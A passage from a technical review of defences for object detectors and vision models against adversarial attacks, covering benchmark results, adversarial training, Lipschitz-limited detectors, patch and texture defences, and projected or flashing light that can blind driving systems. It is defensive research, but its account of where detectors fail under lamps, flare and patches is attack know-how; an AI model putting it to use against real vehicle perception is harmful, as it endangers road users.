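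The next table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost. The OSFD attack was computed on YOLOv3 alone, and the CAA and EBAD attacks on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so the other five detectors faced attacks designed for different networks.

| Detector | Transformer parts | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% |
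| FCOS | None | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% |
| YOLOX | None | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | Backbone | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% |
| DETR | Detection stage | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% |
| DINO | Both | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% |

Winter and colleagues' figures show that modern attacks transfer poorly to DINO, but don't support their broader conclusion that the attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors in general. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost almost 90% of its mAP under OSFD, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone did little better.

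DINO's resistance may come from its particular backbone, its size or its training. One result suggests that the backbone matters. When the researchers computed OSFD on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the same Swin family as DINO's, DINO's loss rose from 27.3% to 40.2%. This is consistent with Nazeri and colleagues' earlier finding that attacks computed on DETR worked best against other versions of DETR.

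The benchmark also contains no attack computed on DINO itself, and a detector that resists attacks made for other models can still fail against one made for it. Winter and colleagues ran an attack called AFOG directly on DETR, which reduced mAP to 13.2. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.6, so they left AFOG out of the main comparison as too fragile. An attacker with full access to a transformer detector can evidently reduce its accuracy severely, at least when nothing alters the image afterwards.

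### Which attacks make the best training images?

In their defence experiments, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked images they had prepared in advance. Unlike in the min-max loop, the images stayed the same while the detector changed. In the results for YOLOv3 below, the number after an attack's name is its strength setting.

| Fine-tuning images | Clean mAP | CAA-30 | EBAD-50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
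|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA-30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD-50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD-50 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD-50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The best all-round mixture was three-quarters OSFD and one-quarter EBAD-50. Compared with training on OSFD alone, it gained 11.3 points against EBAD-50 and lost only 0.2 against OSFD and 0.5 on clean images. OSFD mostly stops a detector from finding objects, while EBAD mostly changes their labels, so each supplied examples of an error that the other rarely caused. Mixing OSFD with CAA-30 helped less. Results were similar for Faster R-CNN, where the same mixture raised mAP against EBAD-50 from 51.5 to 62.1 and lowered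 it by 1.6 points against OSFD computed on that detector.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would resist an attacker who adapts to the defence. Winter and colleagues do not report recomputing the test attacks on the fine-tuned weights, and they appear not to have done so. The YOLOv3 fine-tuned on OSFD scored 73.9 under a weaker version of CAA, slightly more than its 73.5 on clean images. A competent attacker who knew the current weights would never raise the score, because they could leave the image unchanged. Fine-tuning on clean images also raised mAP under a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. The researchers attribute this to the detector adapting to VOC photographs, but changing the weights would also weaken an attack tuned to the old ones.

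The experiment is therefore good evidence about which stored attacks complement each other. Testing the defended detector's worst case would require computing new attacks against that detector.

### Lost accuracy and training time

The loss of clean accuracy varies widely between studies. Zhang and Wang's detector lost 24 points of mAP on VOC, while with the best mixture, Winter and colleagues' YOLOv3 lost less than 3 points and their Faster R-CNN about 5. In the newer study, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned COCO-trained detectors on a fixed set of attacked images. Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch against attacks that kept adapting, which is a much harder task. The smaller loss therefore does not show that fine-tuning on stored attacks is a better defence.

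Some of the lost accuracy may come from details of the network. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (*LipSSD*, 2026) repeated the 2019 method on SSD with a different kind of limit. With batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch, the detector scored 46.6 on clean images. A version without it scored 64.1 and was more robust to every attack tested. The two versions may have differed in other training settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the unavoidable loss of accuracy is smaller than the early results implied.

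Winter and colleagues advise against mixing unaltered images into the training set to protect clean accuracy. When only a quarter of the training images were attacked with CAA-30, YOLOv3 regained 2 points of clean mAP, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. The results for Faster R-CNN were less one-sided. Reducing the share of training images attacked with OSFD from all to a quarter raised clean mAP by 3.3 points and mAP under EBAD-50 by 4.2, but lowered mAP under OSFD by 9.4. A carmaker might accept that trade-off, because clean accuracy affects detection in ordinary scenes, which a car's camera records nearly all the time.

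The other drawback is training time. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as long. Zhang and Wang's single-step method needs much less computation. Chen and colleagues also offer a fast version of their method, which trains on each batch several times in a row and carries the alteration over from one pass to the next. They report that this technique speeds up training by 7 to 30 times.

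Preparing the attacked images in advance moves the work of generating them to before training. On the benchmark's graphics card, one image took an average of 17 seconds with EBAD, 44 with OSFD and 84 with CAA. At that rate, 5,000 OSFD images take about 61 hours. Regenerating them for each of YOLOv3's 50 passes through the data would take more than four months on the same card, which is a strong practical reason to reuse the same images.

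### Limiting how fast the output can change

LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, is a version of SSD that gains robustness without any attacked images in training. Its layers limit how much the output can change when the input changes. For a network g, the limit has the form:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖

The bars denote the L2 norm, which measures overall size as the square root of the sum of the squared values. K is the Lipschitz constant. If K is 1, an alteration of size 2 can change the output by at most 2. The constants of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers can amplify a change by a factor of up to about a million if each has a constant of 2, but only up to 1 if each has a constant of 1.

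LipSSD's layers use nearly orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate signals without stretching or shrinking them much. Lébé and colleagues also replaced the activation and most of the pooling steps with versions that preserve the signal's size. They did not constrain the final stage, which predicts boxes, because it is unclear how well such layers can predict continuous quantities. The limit therefore does not cover the whole detector, and they do not claim a mathematical guarantee for its detections. A looser variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers, which improves clean accuracy but weakens the limit.

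In the table, a "vanishing attack" is meant to erase objects. The limit on the attack applies to its L2 size, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and attack limit | Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under classification attack | mAP under vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
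| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |

On the 20 classes of VOC, LipSSD lost 22 points of clean mAP, much like the early adversarially trained detectors. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, SLipSSD lost no clean mAP and was far more robust than SSD. This is encouraging for road use, but the attack limit on KITTI is very small. The KITTI images were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million colour values. An alteration of size 1 can change every value by about a seventh of one brightness level, or take a single value from zero to its maximum.

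The two approaches can also be combined. On VOC, with a limit of 5, Lébé and colleagues compared SSD and SLipSSD after training both with Zhang and Wang's method. The ordinary SSD was slightly better on clean images and against the attacks used in training, but SLipSSD was better against all four other attacks, by 15 points against one that changes labels. A built-in limit seems to help most against attacks that the trainer did not anticipate, where adversarial training is weakest.

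LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at the same speed afterwards. Its main drawback is that it can't yet use the best modern components, because orthogonal layers cannot start from ordinary pretrained backbones and nobody has found a satisfactory way to limit the attention layers in transformer detectors. Lébé and colleagues also applied the design to FCOS, another one-stage detector. On KITTI, this raised its mAP under the classification attack from 35.1 to 69.0 and lowered its clean mAP from 78.7 to 74.7.

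### Why a lamp exceeds these limits

All these methods prepare a detector for small changes to an image, but a bright lamp causes a large one. If flare from an emergency light raises the pixel values of a patch of dark bodywork from 40 to the maximum of 255, the change is 215, about 27 times the usual limit of 8. L2 limits don't cover it either. If flare raises a patch of only 20 by 20 pixels from 0.2 to 1.0 in all three colours, on a scale of 0 to 1, the change has an L2 norm of about 28, while the largest limit in Lébé and colleagues' tests on VOC was 5.

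Raising ε to 215 would not solve the problem. An attacker could then repaint most of the image, for example by replacing the car with empty road, and training would penalise the detector for missing a car that is no longer in the image. The limit would also allow many patterns that no lamp can produce. Flare adds light, covers connected areas and has a few typical shapes, whereas a PGD attack may brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour. Training a detector on fine-grained changes of 8 levels does little to help it recognise a car from the parts that remain visible around a saturated patch.

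The benchmark by Winter and colleagues does not fill this gap, because they excluded physical attacks on the grounds that lighting and camera angle are hard to standardise. They also leave open whether adversarial training carries over to other weather, lighting or sensors. The min-max objective can cover a lamp if δ ranges over realistic effects of light, described by quantities such as brightness, colour, position and the spread of the flare. The inner search would then look for the most harmful lamp, and its results would be only as realistic as the model of the lamp and the lens.

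## Does adversarial training protect against physical attacks, including light?

Adversarial training can protect a detector well against printed patterns, even patterns unlike those it was trained on. The evidence on light is much more limited and comes from sign classifiers and robot arms rather than object detectors. The work on printed patterns is still a useful guide because a printed patch, like a lamp, makes a large change to part of an image, while most digital attacks make a tiny change to all of it.

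### Combining a patch with faint noise

An adversarial patch is a pattern that a person can hold or wear to hide from a detector. An adversarial texture covers a whole outfit, so it works from more angles and alters far more of the body's appearance. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make one detector resist both by training it on images that combine a small, strong patch with a faint change to the whole image. They did not use patches as large as clothing because a patch of that size can obscure the person the detector is supposed to find.

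For each object in a training photograph, the software adds a patch with a probability of one half. It places the patch at a random point near the middle of the object's box, because a patch in a fixed position would reveal where the edges of the box are. The side of the patch is about 28% of the box's diagonal. For a person's box 60 pixels wide and 80 high, the diagonal is 100 pixels, so the patch is about 28 pixels square and covers about a sixth of the box.

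The software then divides the patch into 64 small squares and computes how steeply the detector's loss changes with the pixels in each. It keeps the 32 squares with the steepest gradients and drops the rest. The altered image is:

x_adv = x + M × δ_patch + δ_global

M is 1 inside the chosen squares and 0 elsewhere. On a 0 to 255 scale, δ_patch can change a pixel value by up to 64, and δ_global can change any value in the image by up to 4. A single gradient calculation is enough to choose the squares, strengthen both alterations and update the detector's weights. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the same group's earlier method, which uses only faint noise.

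Li and colleagues tested how well the detectors found people, using attacks they computed against each defence. The scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which finds and removes patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise alone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
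| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The last two columns show protection against texture attacks, which PBCAT's training did not include. Jedi did well against patches but failed against textures, much as SentiNet failed against projections that covered a whole sign.

The faint noise was essential. A detector trained only on square patches scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly worse than an ordinary detector, and below 2 against both textures. Adding the noise raised these three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5, but the two texture scores were still lower than with noise alone. Breaking each patch into squares and keeping a random half of them raised the camouflage score to 47.0, above the 39.6 from noise alone, but the score against the repeating texture was only 14.2. Patches improved on noise alone against both textures only when the software kept the most damaging squares. In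 a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width cut the score against the repeating texture from 50.8 to 24.6.

The gains also depend on the detector. PBCAT raised the camouflage score of DN-DETR, a transformer detector, from 2.8 to 56.8, but DN-DETR scored only 16.8 against the repeating texture. FCOS scored higher against the repeating texture (55.1) than against camouflage (26.0). Li and colleagues left out YOLO because PBCAT needs a backbone that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO's custom design.

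Nearly all these tests were digital. The physical test used four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and the paper reports that the PBCAT detector found them in "most frames" but gives no count. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing errors and changing illumination weaken a pattern in the real world. That is reasonable for clothing but a poor assumption for a lamp, because a real camera adds flare, saturation and uneven exposure, which could make the real attack more effective than a simple digital overlay.

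### When the pattern becomes a clue

Adversarial training can also cause false detections. If every adversarial texture in the training images is on a person, the detector can learn to treat the texture itself as evidence of a person. It then detects people wearing adversarial clothing, but may also report a person when the same cloth is on a hanger.

Huang, Ren and colleagues measured this effect in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (2026). A detector trained with AT-Mix reported a person in 46.9% of test inputs that contained only texture. Their own method, InsCAT, reduced the rate to 7.3%. It trains the detector to produce similar internal features for a person with and without the texture, and different features for the texture alone. The attack used in training keeps adapting to the detector, as in adversarial training proper.

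InsCAT reached an average precision of 82.3% against eight textures rendered into driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset, 11.1 points above the best competing method. In physical tests with printed garments, it had an F1 score of 96.6% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with PBCAT's because the scenes and textures differ.

The same shortcut could easily arise with emergency lights. If every synthetic flash in a training set is on a car, a detector may learn to associate flashes with cars and report a car when a beacon flashes on a roadside barrier, while still scoring very well on lit cars. The training set therefore needs flashes on empty roads, poles and buildings, with no car in the labels.

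### Random patches for aerial cameras

Generating an attack for every training step may not always be necessary or practical. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect detectors that find cars in aerial photographs, where a site may have only a few hundred labelled images. Adversarial fine-tuning was unstable and gave poor results in every setting.

ARMOR places patches of random pixels on the cars instead. It also blacks out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes, so that the detector has to rely on the car itself. Training only on blacked-out images caused many false detections, probably because the detector learned that anything not black was a car. Wang and colleagues therefore train first on ordinary images, then on blacked-out ones, and then on a mixture. This is fine-tuning on augmented data rather than adversarial training in the strict sense, because no step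 searches for the most damaging patch.

In the tests, the attacker puts a printed pattern on a car's roof. The table gives the average detection confidence for the cars. The transferred patch targets the undefended detector, and the adaptive patch targets the defence.

| Test | Undefended | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transferred patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
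| Street, adaptive patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, transferred patch, printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, transferred patch, printed | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The printed patch worked about as well as the digital one, and ARMOR resisted both. However, the average of 0.62 had a standard deviation of 0.20, so the detector would probably miss some cars at a threshold of 0.5. When Wang and colleagues tried other ways of computing the adaptive patch, the most effective attack reduced the average to 0.48. The street images are an easy test of generalisation, because the 780 training images and the 63 test images came from the same video feed.

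ARMOR did worst on clean images of moving toy cars, where motion blur changed the cars' appearance. A detector that has learned to ignore the background has fewer other cues to use when the object looks unfamiliar. That could be a problem under a flashing lamp, where flare may hide much of a car but leave the road and the car's shadow visible.

### A detector that changes from frame to frame

An attacker who optimises a pattern needs a fixed target. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, try to deny them one by generating new detectors for every frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the weights of an ordinary detector:

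new weights = original weights + B × A

A and B are narrow matrices, so the network produces far fewer numbers than a full set of weights. For a small YOLO model, this reduces the network from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Each new detector also receives a slightly different transformation of the image. In the basic design, ten detectors run on the frame, and the system keeps any object that at least one of them finds.

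Keeping every detection includes the false ones, so Wu and colleagues use the disagreement between the detectors to separate real objects under attack from ordinary false detections. Running many detectors is also slow. On a compact computer for vehicles, the small YOLO model processed 66.9 frames a second, while ten generated models together processed 5.4. A second version therefore runs a single detector and a tracker, and runs the other detectors only when an object suddenly disappears.

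AdROD is trained only on clean images, so it does not depend on guessing the attack. The attacker may know the whole design except the random numbers. Wu and colleagues report that AdROD outperformed five other defences and generalised better than the adversarially trained detectors they tested. In a driving simulation, a car using AdROD stopped safely at a stop sign carrying adversarial patches.

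Their definition of an attack includes patterns projected onto a sign, but the physical tests used patches. Randomness should help against a projection optimised for one network. It helps less against an emergency lamp, which was never optimised for any network, and none of the ten detectors can recover a car from pixels that the lamp has saturated. The version with a tracker calls in the extra detectors when a tracked sign disappears, so it also fails to call them in if a steady projection hides the sign from the moment it comes into view.

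### Adversarially trained classifiers under a projector

Lovisotto and colleagues tested adversarial training directly against projected light, but only for the two traffic-sign classifiers. They trained both networks from scratch with an added loss on images altered by a single gradient step of size 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that step is 51 levels out of 255, much larger than the limit of 8 common in work on detectors. The training images contained no projected light.

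The table gives the share of frames in which each classifier failed to recognise the stop sign under the projection. (The undefended rates are from the second set of figures mentioned earlier.)

| Ambient light | GTSRB, undefended | GTSRB, adversarially trained | LISA, undefended | LISA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 20.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| 180 lux | 90.5% | 23.6% | 100.0% | 0.9% |
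| 300 lux | 56.5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| 440 lux | 56.3% | 40.2% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 600 lux | 12.8% | 10.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on clean signs hardly changed, falling from 98.47% to 98.08% for GTSRB and from 95.90% to 95.55% for LISA. The almost complete protection for LISA may not be entirely due to adversarial training, because the projections targeted the old weights and, as with the stored attacks on YOLOv3, new weights alone can weaken them. For example, the projections computed for LISA fooled the undefended GTSRB classifier in only 6.8% of frames at 120 lux. A LISA classifier retrained in the ordinary way might also have resisted many of them.

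Another comparison in the same paper partly avoids this problem. At 600 lux, projections computed for the YOLOv3 detector made the undefended GTSRB classifier fail in 32.5% of frames and the undefended LISA classifier in 27.4%, while the adversarially trained versions failed in none. The projections weren't computed for any of these classifiers, so the improvement does not come from a change in the attacker's target. It could still come from better training in general, because the researchers thought the original classifiers had seen too little variety in their training images.

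On GTSRB, the defended classifier failed more than twice as often at 300 lux as at 120 lux, which is also odd because the projection stands out less in brighter surroundings. Each light level had its own pattern, so perhaps the 300 lux pattern transferred better to the defended classifier. Whatever the reason, a carmaker could not assume that a defence tested in the dark would do at least as well at dusk.

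Lovisotto and colleagues also tried randomly resizing and padding the image before classification. This hardly helped in dim light, and at 600 lux it raised GTSRB's failure rate from 12.8% to 51.4%. The attackers had already optimised their projections to survive changes of size and position, so these transformations did little to disrupt them. Random transformations therefore seem a weak defence without the changes to the weights that AdROD adds.

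### Replacing the pixel limit with a model of light

A more direct defence would train the detector on simulated light and search for the most harmful light at each step. The objective keeps the min-max form but replaces the limit on pixel changes with limits on a lamp or projector:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over φ in Φ of L(f_θ(R(x, φ)), y) ]

Here φ is a short list of numbers describing the light, such as its position, size, colour, brightness and timing. Φ is the range of values the trainer allows. The light model R takes the clean image x and computes how the camera would record the scene with that light added. As before, f_θ is the detector, L is its loss, and y is the correct boxes and labels.

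The objective is easy to write down. Most of the work is in R. For one colour channel at one point in the image, a reasonable starting point is:

reading = the smaller of m and k × (E + r × (A + P)) + F

The term k × r × (A + P) is the earlier projector formula, which covers reflected ambient light (A) and added light (P). E is light the object emits, which is zero for a painted sign but not for a traffic light. F is flare inside the lens, and m is the sensor's maximum reading. A projector mainly changes P, while a lamp facing the camera mainly changes F.

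These quantities add up in the raw sensor reading, before the camera processes the image, which usually brightens dark areas. Suppose the processing raises each reading, on a scale of 0 to 1, to the power of 1/2.2. Adding 0.1 to the reading then raises a pixel from 100 to 130, but raises a brighter one from 200 to only 215. A light model that added 30 levels to both would exaggerate the effect on bright areas. For pulsed light, the model also needs to compute the light reaching each row or each exposure, and φ needs to include the pulse's start time. If a tracker follows the detector, the training examples should be short videos, because separate frames cannot show how long the detector loses a car.

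The trainer can then search for the worst light in two ways. One is to follow gradients, as PGD does, which requires a differentiable light model. Lovisotto and colleagues trained a small network of this kind for their attack. They needed only 27 projected colours to fit it, but they switched the projection off for ten frames between colours because the camera needed several frames to adjust. The resulting model was accurate for one surface, one camera and one level of ambient light, whereas a defender would need a model that covers thousands of surfaces. Gradients also vanish where the sensor is saturated, because making the lamp slightly brighter or dimmer leaves the reading at its maximum. The search can therefore get stuck on the bright lamps that matter most.

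The other way is to draw several random lights, run the detector on each and train on the one with the highest loss. This works with any simulator, including one that models saturation and on-off pulses. Suppose 5% of the allowed settings make the detector miss a car. One random draw has a 5% chance of finding such a setting, while 16 draws have a 56% chance of finding at least one. The detector then has to process 16 images to train on one, which takes a lot of computation but much less than searching over every pixel.

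The limits on φ matter as much as the search. If Φ allows a lamp that hides the car completely, the detector learns to report cars that are not visible. PBCAT's trouble with large patches is a reason for caution here. The trainer could cap the share of each object that the lamp saturates, and set the brightness of a projection relative to the ambient light. If the limits are too narrow, however, training may prepare the detector only for the trainer's own lamps. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for adversarial fine-tuning, similarly argues that conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches.

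PBCAT, InsCAT and ARMOR were all built for printed patterns, so their results don't establish that adversarial training would work for light. They do suggest some design choices, such as adding faint noise over the whole image and including training images that show the pattern without the object. Caracetamol, the defence from the PaniCar study, is trained on synthetic flashes, but its training does not search for the worst one.

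### Robots that stopped using colour

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that training vision-language-action models on altered light can succeed for a bad reason. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The attack is a fixed spotlight described by six numbers: three for colour, and one each for intensity, height and beam width. The researchers used a 300-trial search to find the light that pushed the arm furthest off course.

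In simulation, a model called SmolVLA completed 89.4% of one set of tasks in normal light, 7.8% under random spotlights and none under the optimised spotlight. After the researchers trained it on images with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, it completed 89.8% in normal light and 93.2% under the optimised spotlight.

But the model had largely stopped using colour. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the images to greyscale, it still completed 90.5% of the tasks, while the original model fell to 10.0%. Any hue could become any other during training, so colour carried little information, and the simulated tasks rarely required colour.

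Adversarial training made a real robot arm worse at picking up a red or a blue ball on instruction in normal light. The arm succeeded in 48.8% of trials with the adversarially trained model, about as often as if it had picked a ball at random, compared with 78.8% with the original model. With the adversarially trained model, it chose the wrong colour in 37 of its 41 failures.

The researchers' remedy, ChromaGuard, makes the same random changes but leaves hue alone. They write its objective in min-max form but approximate the inner search with random draws, because a full search would take too much computation. The table gives success rates for SmolVLA on the real arm. The colour task used two balls, and the other task used one red ball.

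| Training | Single ball, normal light | Single ball, spotlight | Colour task, normal light | Colour task, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties altered | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

On the single ball, ChromaGuard was as robust as the broader training, and it did far better on the colour task. It worked against red, blue and green spotlights even though its training had included no changes of hue. Wide changes of brightness and saturation seem to have mattered more. When those ranges were narrower, success on the colour task under the spotlight fell to 45.0%.

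The benefit was much less clear for a second model, π0.5. On the colour task under the spotlight, ChromaGuard reached 55.0% and the broader training 47.5%, a difference well within the margin of error for 80 trials. π0.5 often chose the wrong colour even without altered training images. The spotlight never moved or flickered, and the researchers did not test an attacker who adapts during the task.

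### Signals whose colour matters

Watanabe and colleagues did not test object detectors, which may react differently, but the mechanism is general. Training on images in which colour changes but the label stays the same teaches a network to ignore colour. This does little harm when the task is to find cars, which can be any colour, and it may even help under blue and red emergency lamps, but it is a serious mistake for traffic lights. Red and green are 120 degrees apart on the usual colour wheel, so an unrestricted change of hue can turn a red light green while its label is still "red".

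Many detectors use one shared backbone to find cars and traffic signals, so hue changes in training that are meant to protect the detection of cars could weaken the reading of signals. Ordinary tests might not reveal the damage, because a detector could read a vertical traffic light from the position of the lit lamp and score well without using colour. It would then have trouble with horizontal lights, with single flashing signals, and at night when the housing is too dark to show which lamp is lit. Brake lights and emergency beacons raise the same concern.

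A physical light model avoids the crudest version of this error because, in the formula above, a traffic light's own light E stays the same whatever the attacker adds, whereas a change of hue alters the whole image, including the signal. Added light can still make the signal's colour ambiguous. Suppose a green signal reads 20 in red and 200 in green, and flare from a red lamp adds 150 to the red channel. The camera records 170 and 200, which looks yellow. Training the detector to label this "green" might make it misread a real amber light. Keeping hue fixed, as ChromaGuard does, would leave such cases out of training, so the detector would first encounter them on the road.

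For signals, the added light should be limited so that one colour does not look like another, unless the lamp's position or earlier frames still identify it. Beyond that limit, the safer output is probably "signal, colour unknown", which the planning software can treat as a reason to slow down. The greyscale test is an easy check on any detector trained this way. If the detector's accuracy on signal colours barely falls when the images lose their colour, it is using something other than colour to identify them.

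## How well does fine-tuning on synthetic flashing lights work?

Night photographs of emergency vehicles with flashing lights are scarce, so Feldman and colleagues added artificial flashes to ordinary night photographs and fine-tuned detectors on them. Their defence against the PaniCar effect, Caracetamol, combines a detector fine-tuned this way with a network that tries to remove the flashes from each frame. On real footage of emergency vehicles, Caracetamol raised the confidence of two detectors considerably and that of a third only a little. But the researchers measured little besides confidence, so it is unclear how many more cars a driver assistance system would find with Caracetamol, or how often it would report cars that weren't there.

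### How Caracetamol processes a frame

Caracetamol is software for a car with a single camera. It runs two detectors on each frame. The car's original detector processes the untouched frame, and a fine-tuned copy processes a version from which a denoiser has removed the flashes. A combiner then merges the two lists of detections.

The researchers keep the original detector running so that the system still works well in ordinary driving, because fine-tuning can make a network worse at things it used to do well. They intend the merged list to include everything the original detector found, which guards against new misses. The list can still contain new false detections, since a false car from either detector can end up in it. They do not explain how the combiner merges two boxes around the same car or which score it keeps.

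According to Feldman and colleagues' web page, the first version of the study used a classifier to check for flashing lights, followed by several fine-tuned detectors and a combiner. The gains reported there, 0.21 in detection and a 0.19 narrower range of confidence, are averages for YOLO, Faster R-CNN and SSD. They are not directly comparable with the later version's figures, because that version has a denoiser and no classifier.

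The denoiser comes from CycleGAN, a method for translating one kind of picture into another without matched pairs. Matched pairs would be hard to collect here, because they would have to show the same traffic at the same moment with the lamps on and off. CycleGAN trains two generators together. One, G, adds flashes to an ordinary picture, and the other, F, removes them. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic results. A second loss discourages the generators from changing the rest of the scene:

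cycle loss = average of |F(G(a)) − a| + average of |G(F(b)) − b|

Here a is a picture without flashes and b is a picture with them. If G adds a flash to a and F then removes it, the result should match a.

The researchers trained the two generators for 200 passes over about 1,000 pictures without flashes from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images, and about 1,000 pictures with flashes from YouTube. The two groups therefore also differ in cameras, video compression and types of vehicle, and the generators may have learned some of those differences too. The cycle loss also cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. Where a lamp has saturated the picture, F can only fill in something plausible, which may not match the car that was there.

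### Two ways to add a flash

The researchers selected night scenes from BDD100K by taking the images with an average brightness below 60, which gave them about 27,500. They made two training sets from these images, using the CycleGAN generator G to add the flashes in one and a short script in the other.

The script draws a small rectangle of red or blue light at a random place in the image, adds white light in the same place, and blurs both into a wide glow. The brightness of the glow at a distance of d pixels from the centre is roughly:

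glow(d) = glow(0) × exp(−d² / (2 × 100²))

The glow has 61% of its central brightness at 100 pixels from the centre and 14% at 200 pixels, so it forms a broad, soft haze in an image 1,280 pixels wide. The script caps values at 255, which gives a very bright glow a flat centre. The haze has none of the streaks or reflected spots of real flare, and no sharply outlined lamp.

Placing the flashes at random positions is sensible. The researchers wanted to cover an attacker who puts a lamp in a tree or on the ground, but random placement also means that many flashes appear away from any car. This makes it harder for the detector to learn that a flash means a car, the kind of shortcut that Huang and colleagues found with adversarial clothing. The CycleGAN set lacks this protection because the generator, rather than the script, determines where the flashes go. The generator was trained on pictures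 of emergency vehicles, so it may tend to put flashes on or near vehicles.

Each training set also includes the unaltered daytime images. But every image classed as a night scene has an added flash, so fine-tuning included no ordinary night scenes. The detectors could have learned to associate dark images with a glow. Including a few thousand night images without flashes would have been an easy precaution.

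### Why this is not adversarial training

The word "adversarial" in CycleGAN's full name, cycle-consistent generative adversarial network, refers to the contest between its generators and discriminators. The object detector plays no part in that contest. The researchers prepared all the flashes before fine-tuning began, and neither the script nor the generator looked for flashes that would raise the detector's loss. The training objective is therefore an average:

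min over θ of the average over (x, y) and φ of L(f_θ(R(x, φ)), y)

As before, R(x, φ) is the image x with added light that has properties φ. Adversarial training would replace the average over φ with a search for the worst φ.

The difference between training on random flashes and searching for the worst ones matters when harmful flashes are rare. Suppose one flash in 20 would make the detector miss a car. About 1,375 of the 27,500 night images would contain a harmful flash, and the detector would train on the same 1,375 on every pass. A search for the worst flash would find many more harmful flashes, including new ones as the detector improved. Training on random flashes is still a reasonable first defence against ordinary emergency lights, which nobody has optimised to fool the detector.

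### Results on real footage

The researchers tested the detectors on YouTube footage of real emergency vehicles, with a variety of cameras, angles and flash patterns. The full collection has 243 videos and more than 30,000 frames. Testing on real footage is one of the study's strengths, because a detector could easily learn to handle synthetic flashing lights and still fail on real ones.

The table gives each detector's average confidence. The original detectors had learned from COCO.

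| Set-up | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Original detector with denoiser | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned on scripted flashes | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned on scripted flashes, with denoiser | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned on CycleGAN flashes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on CycleGAN flashes, with denoiser | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

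For Faster R-CNN, fine-tuning on scripted flashes produced nearly all of the improvement. The denoiser added only 0.01 and slightly widened the range between low and high scores, from 0.49 to 0.53. For YOLOv3, fine-tuning alone raised the average by 0.04 and the denoiser alone lowered it by 0.02, yet together they raised it by 0.21. SSD got worse with fine-tuning alone but improved by 0.07 with both.

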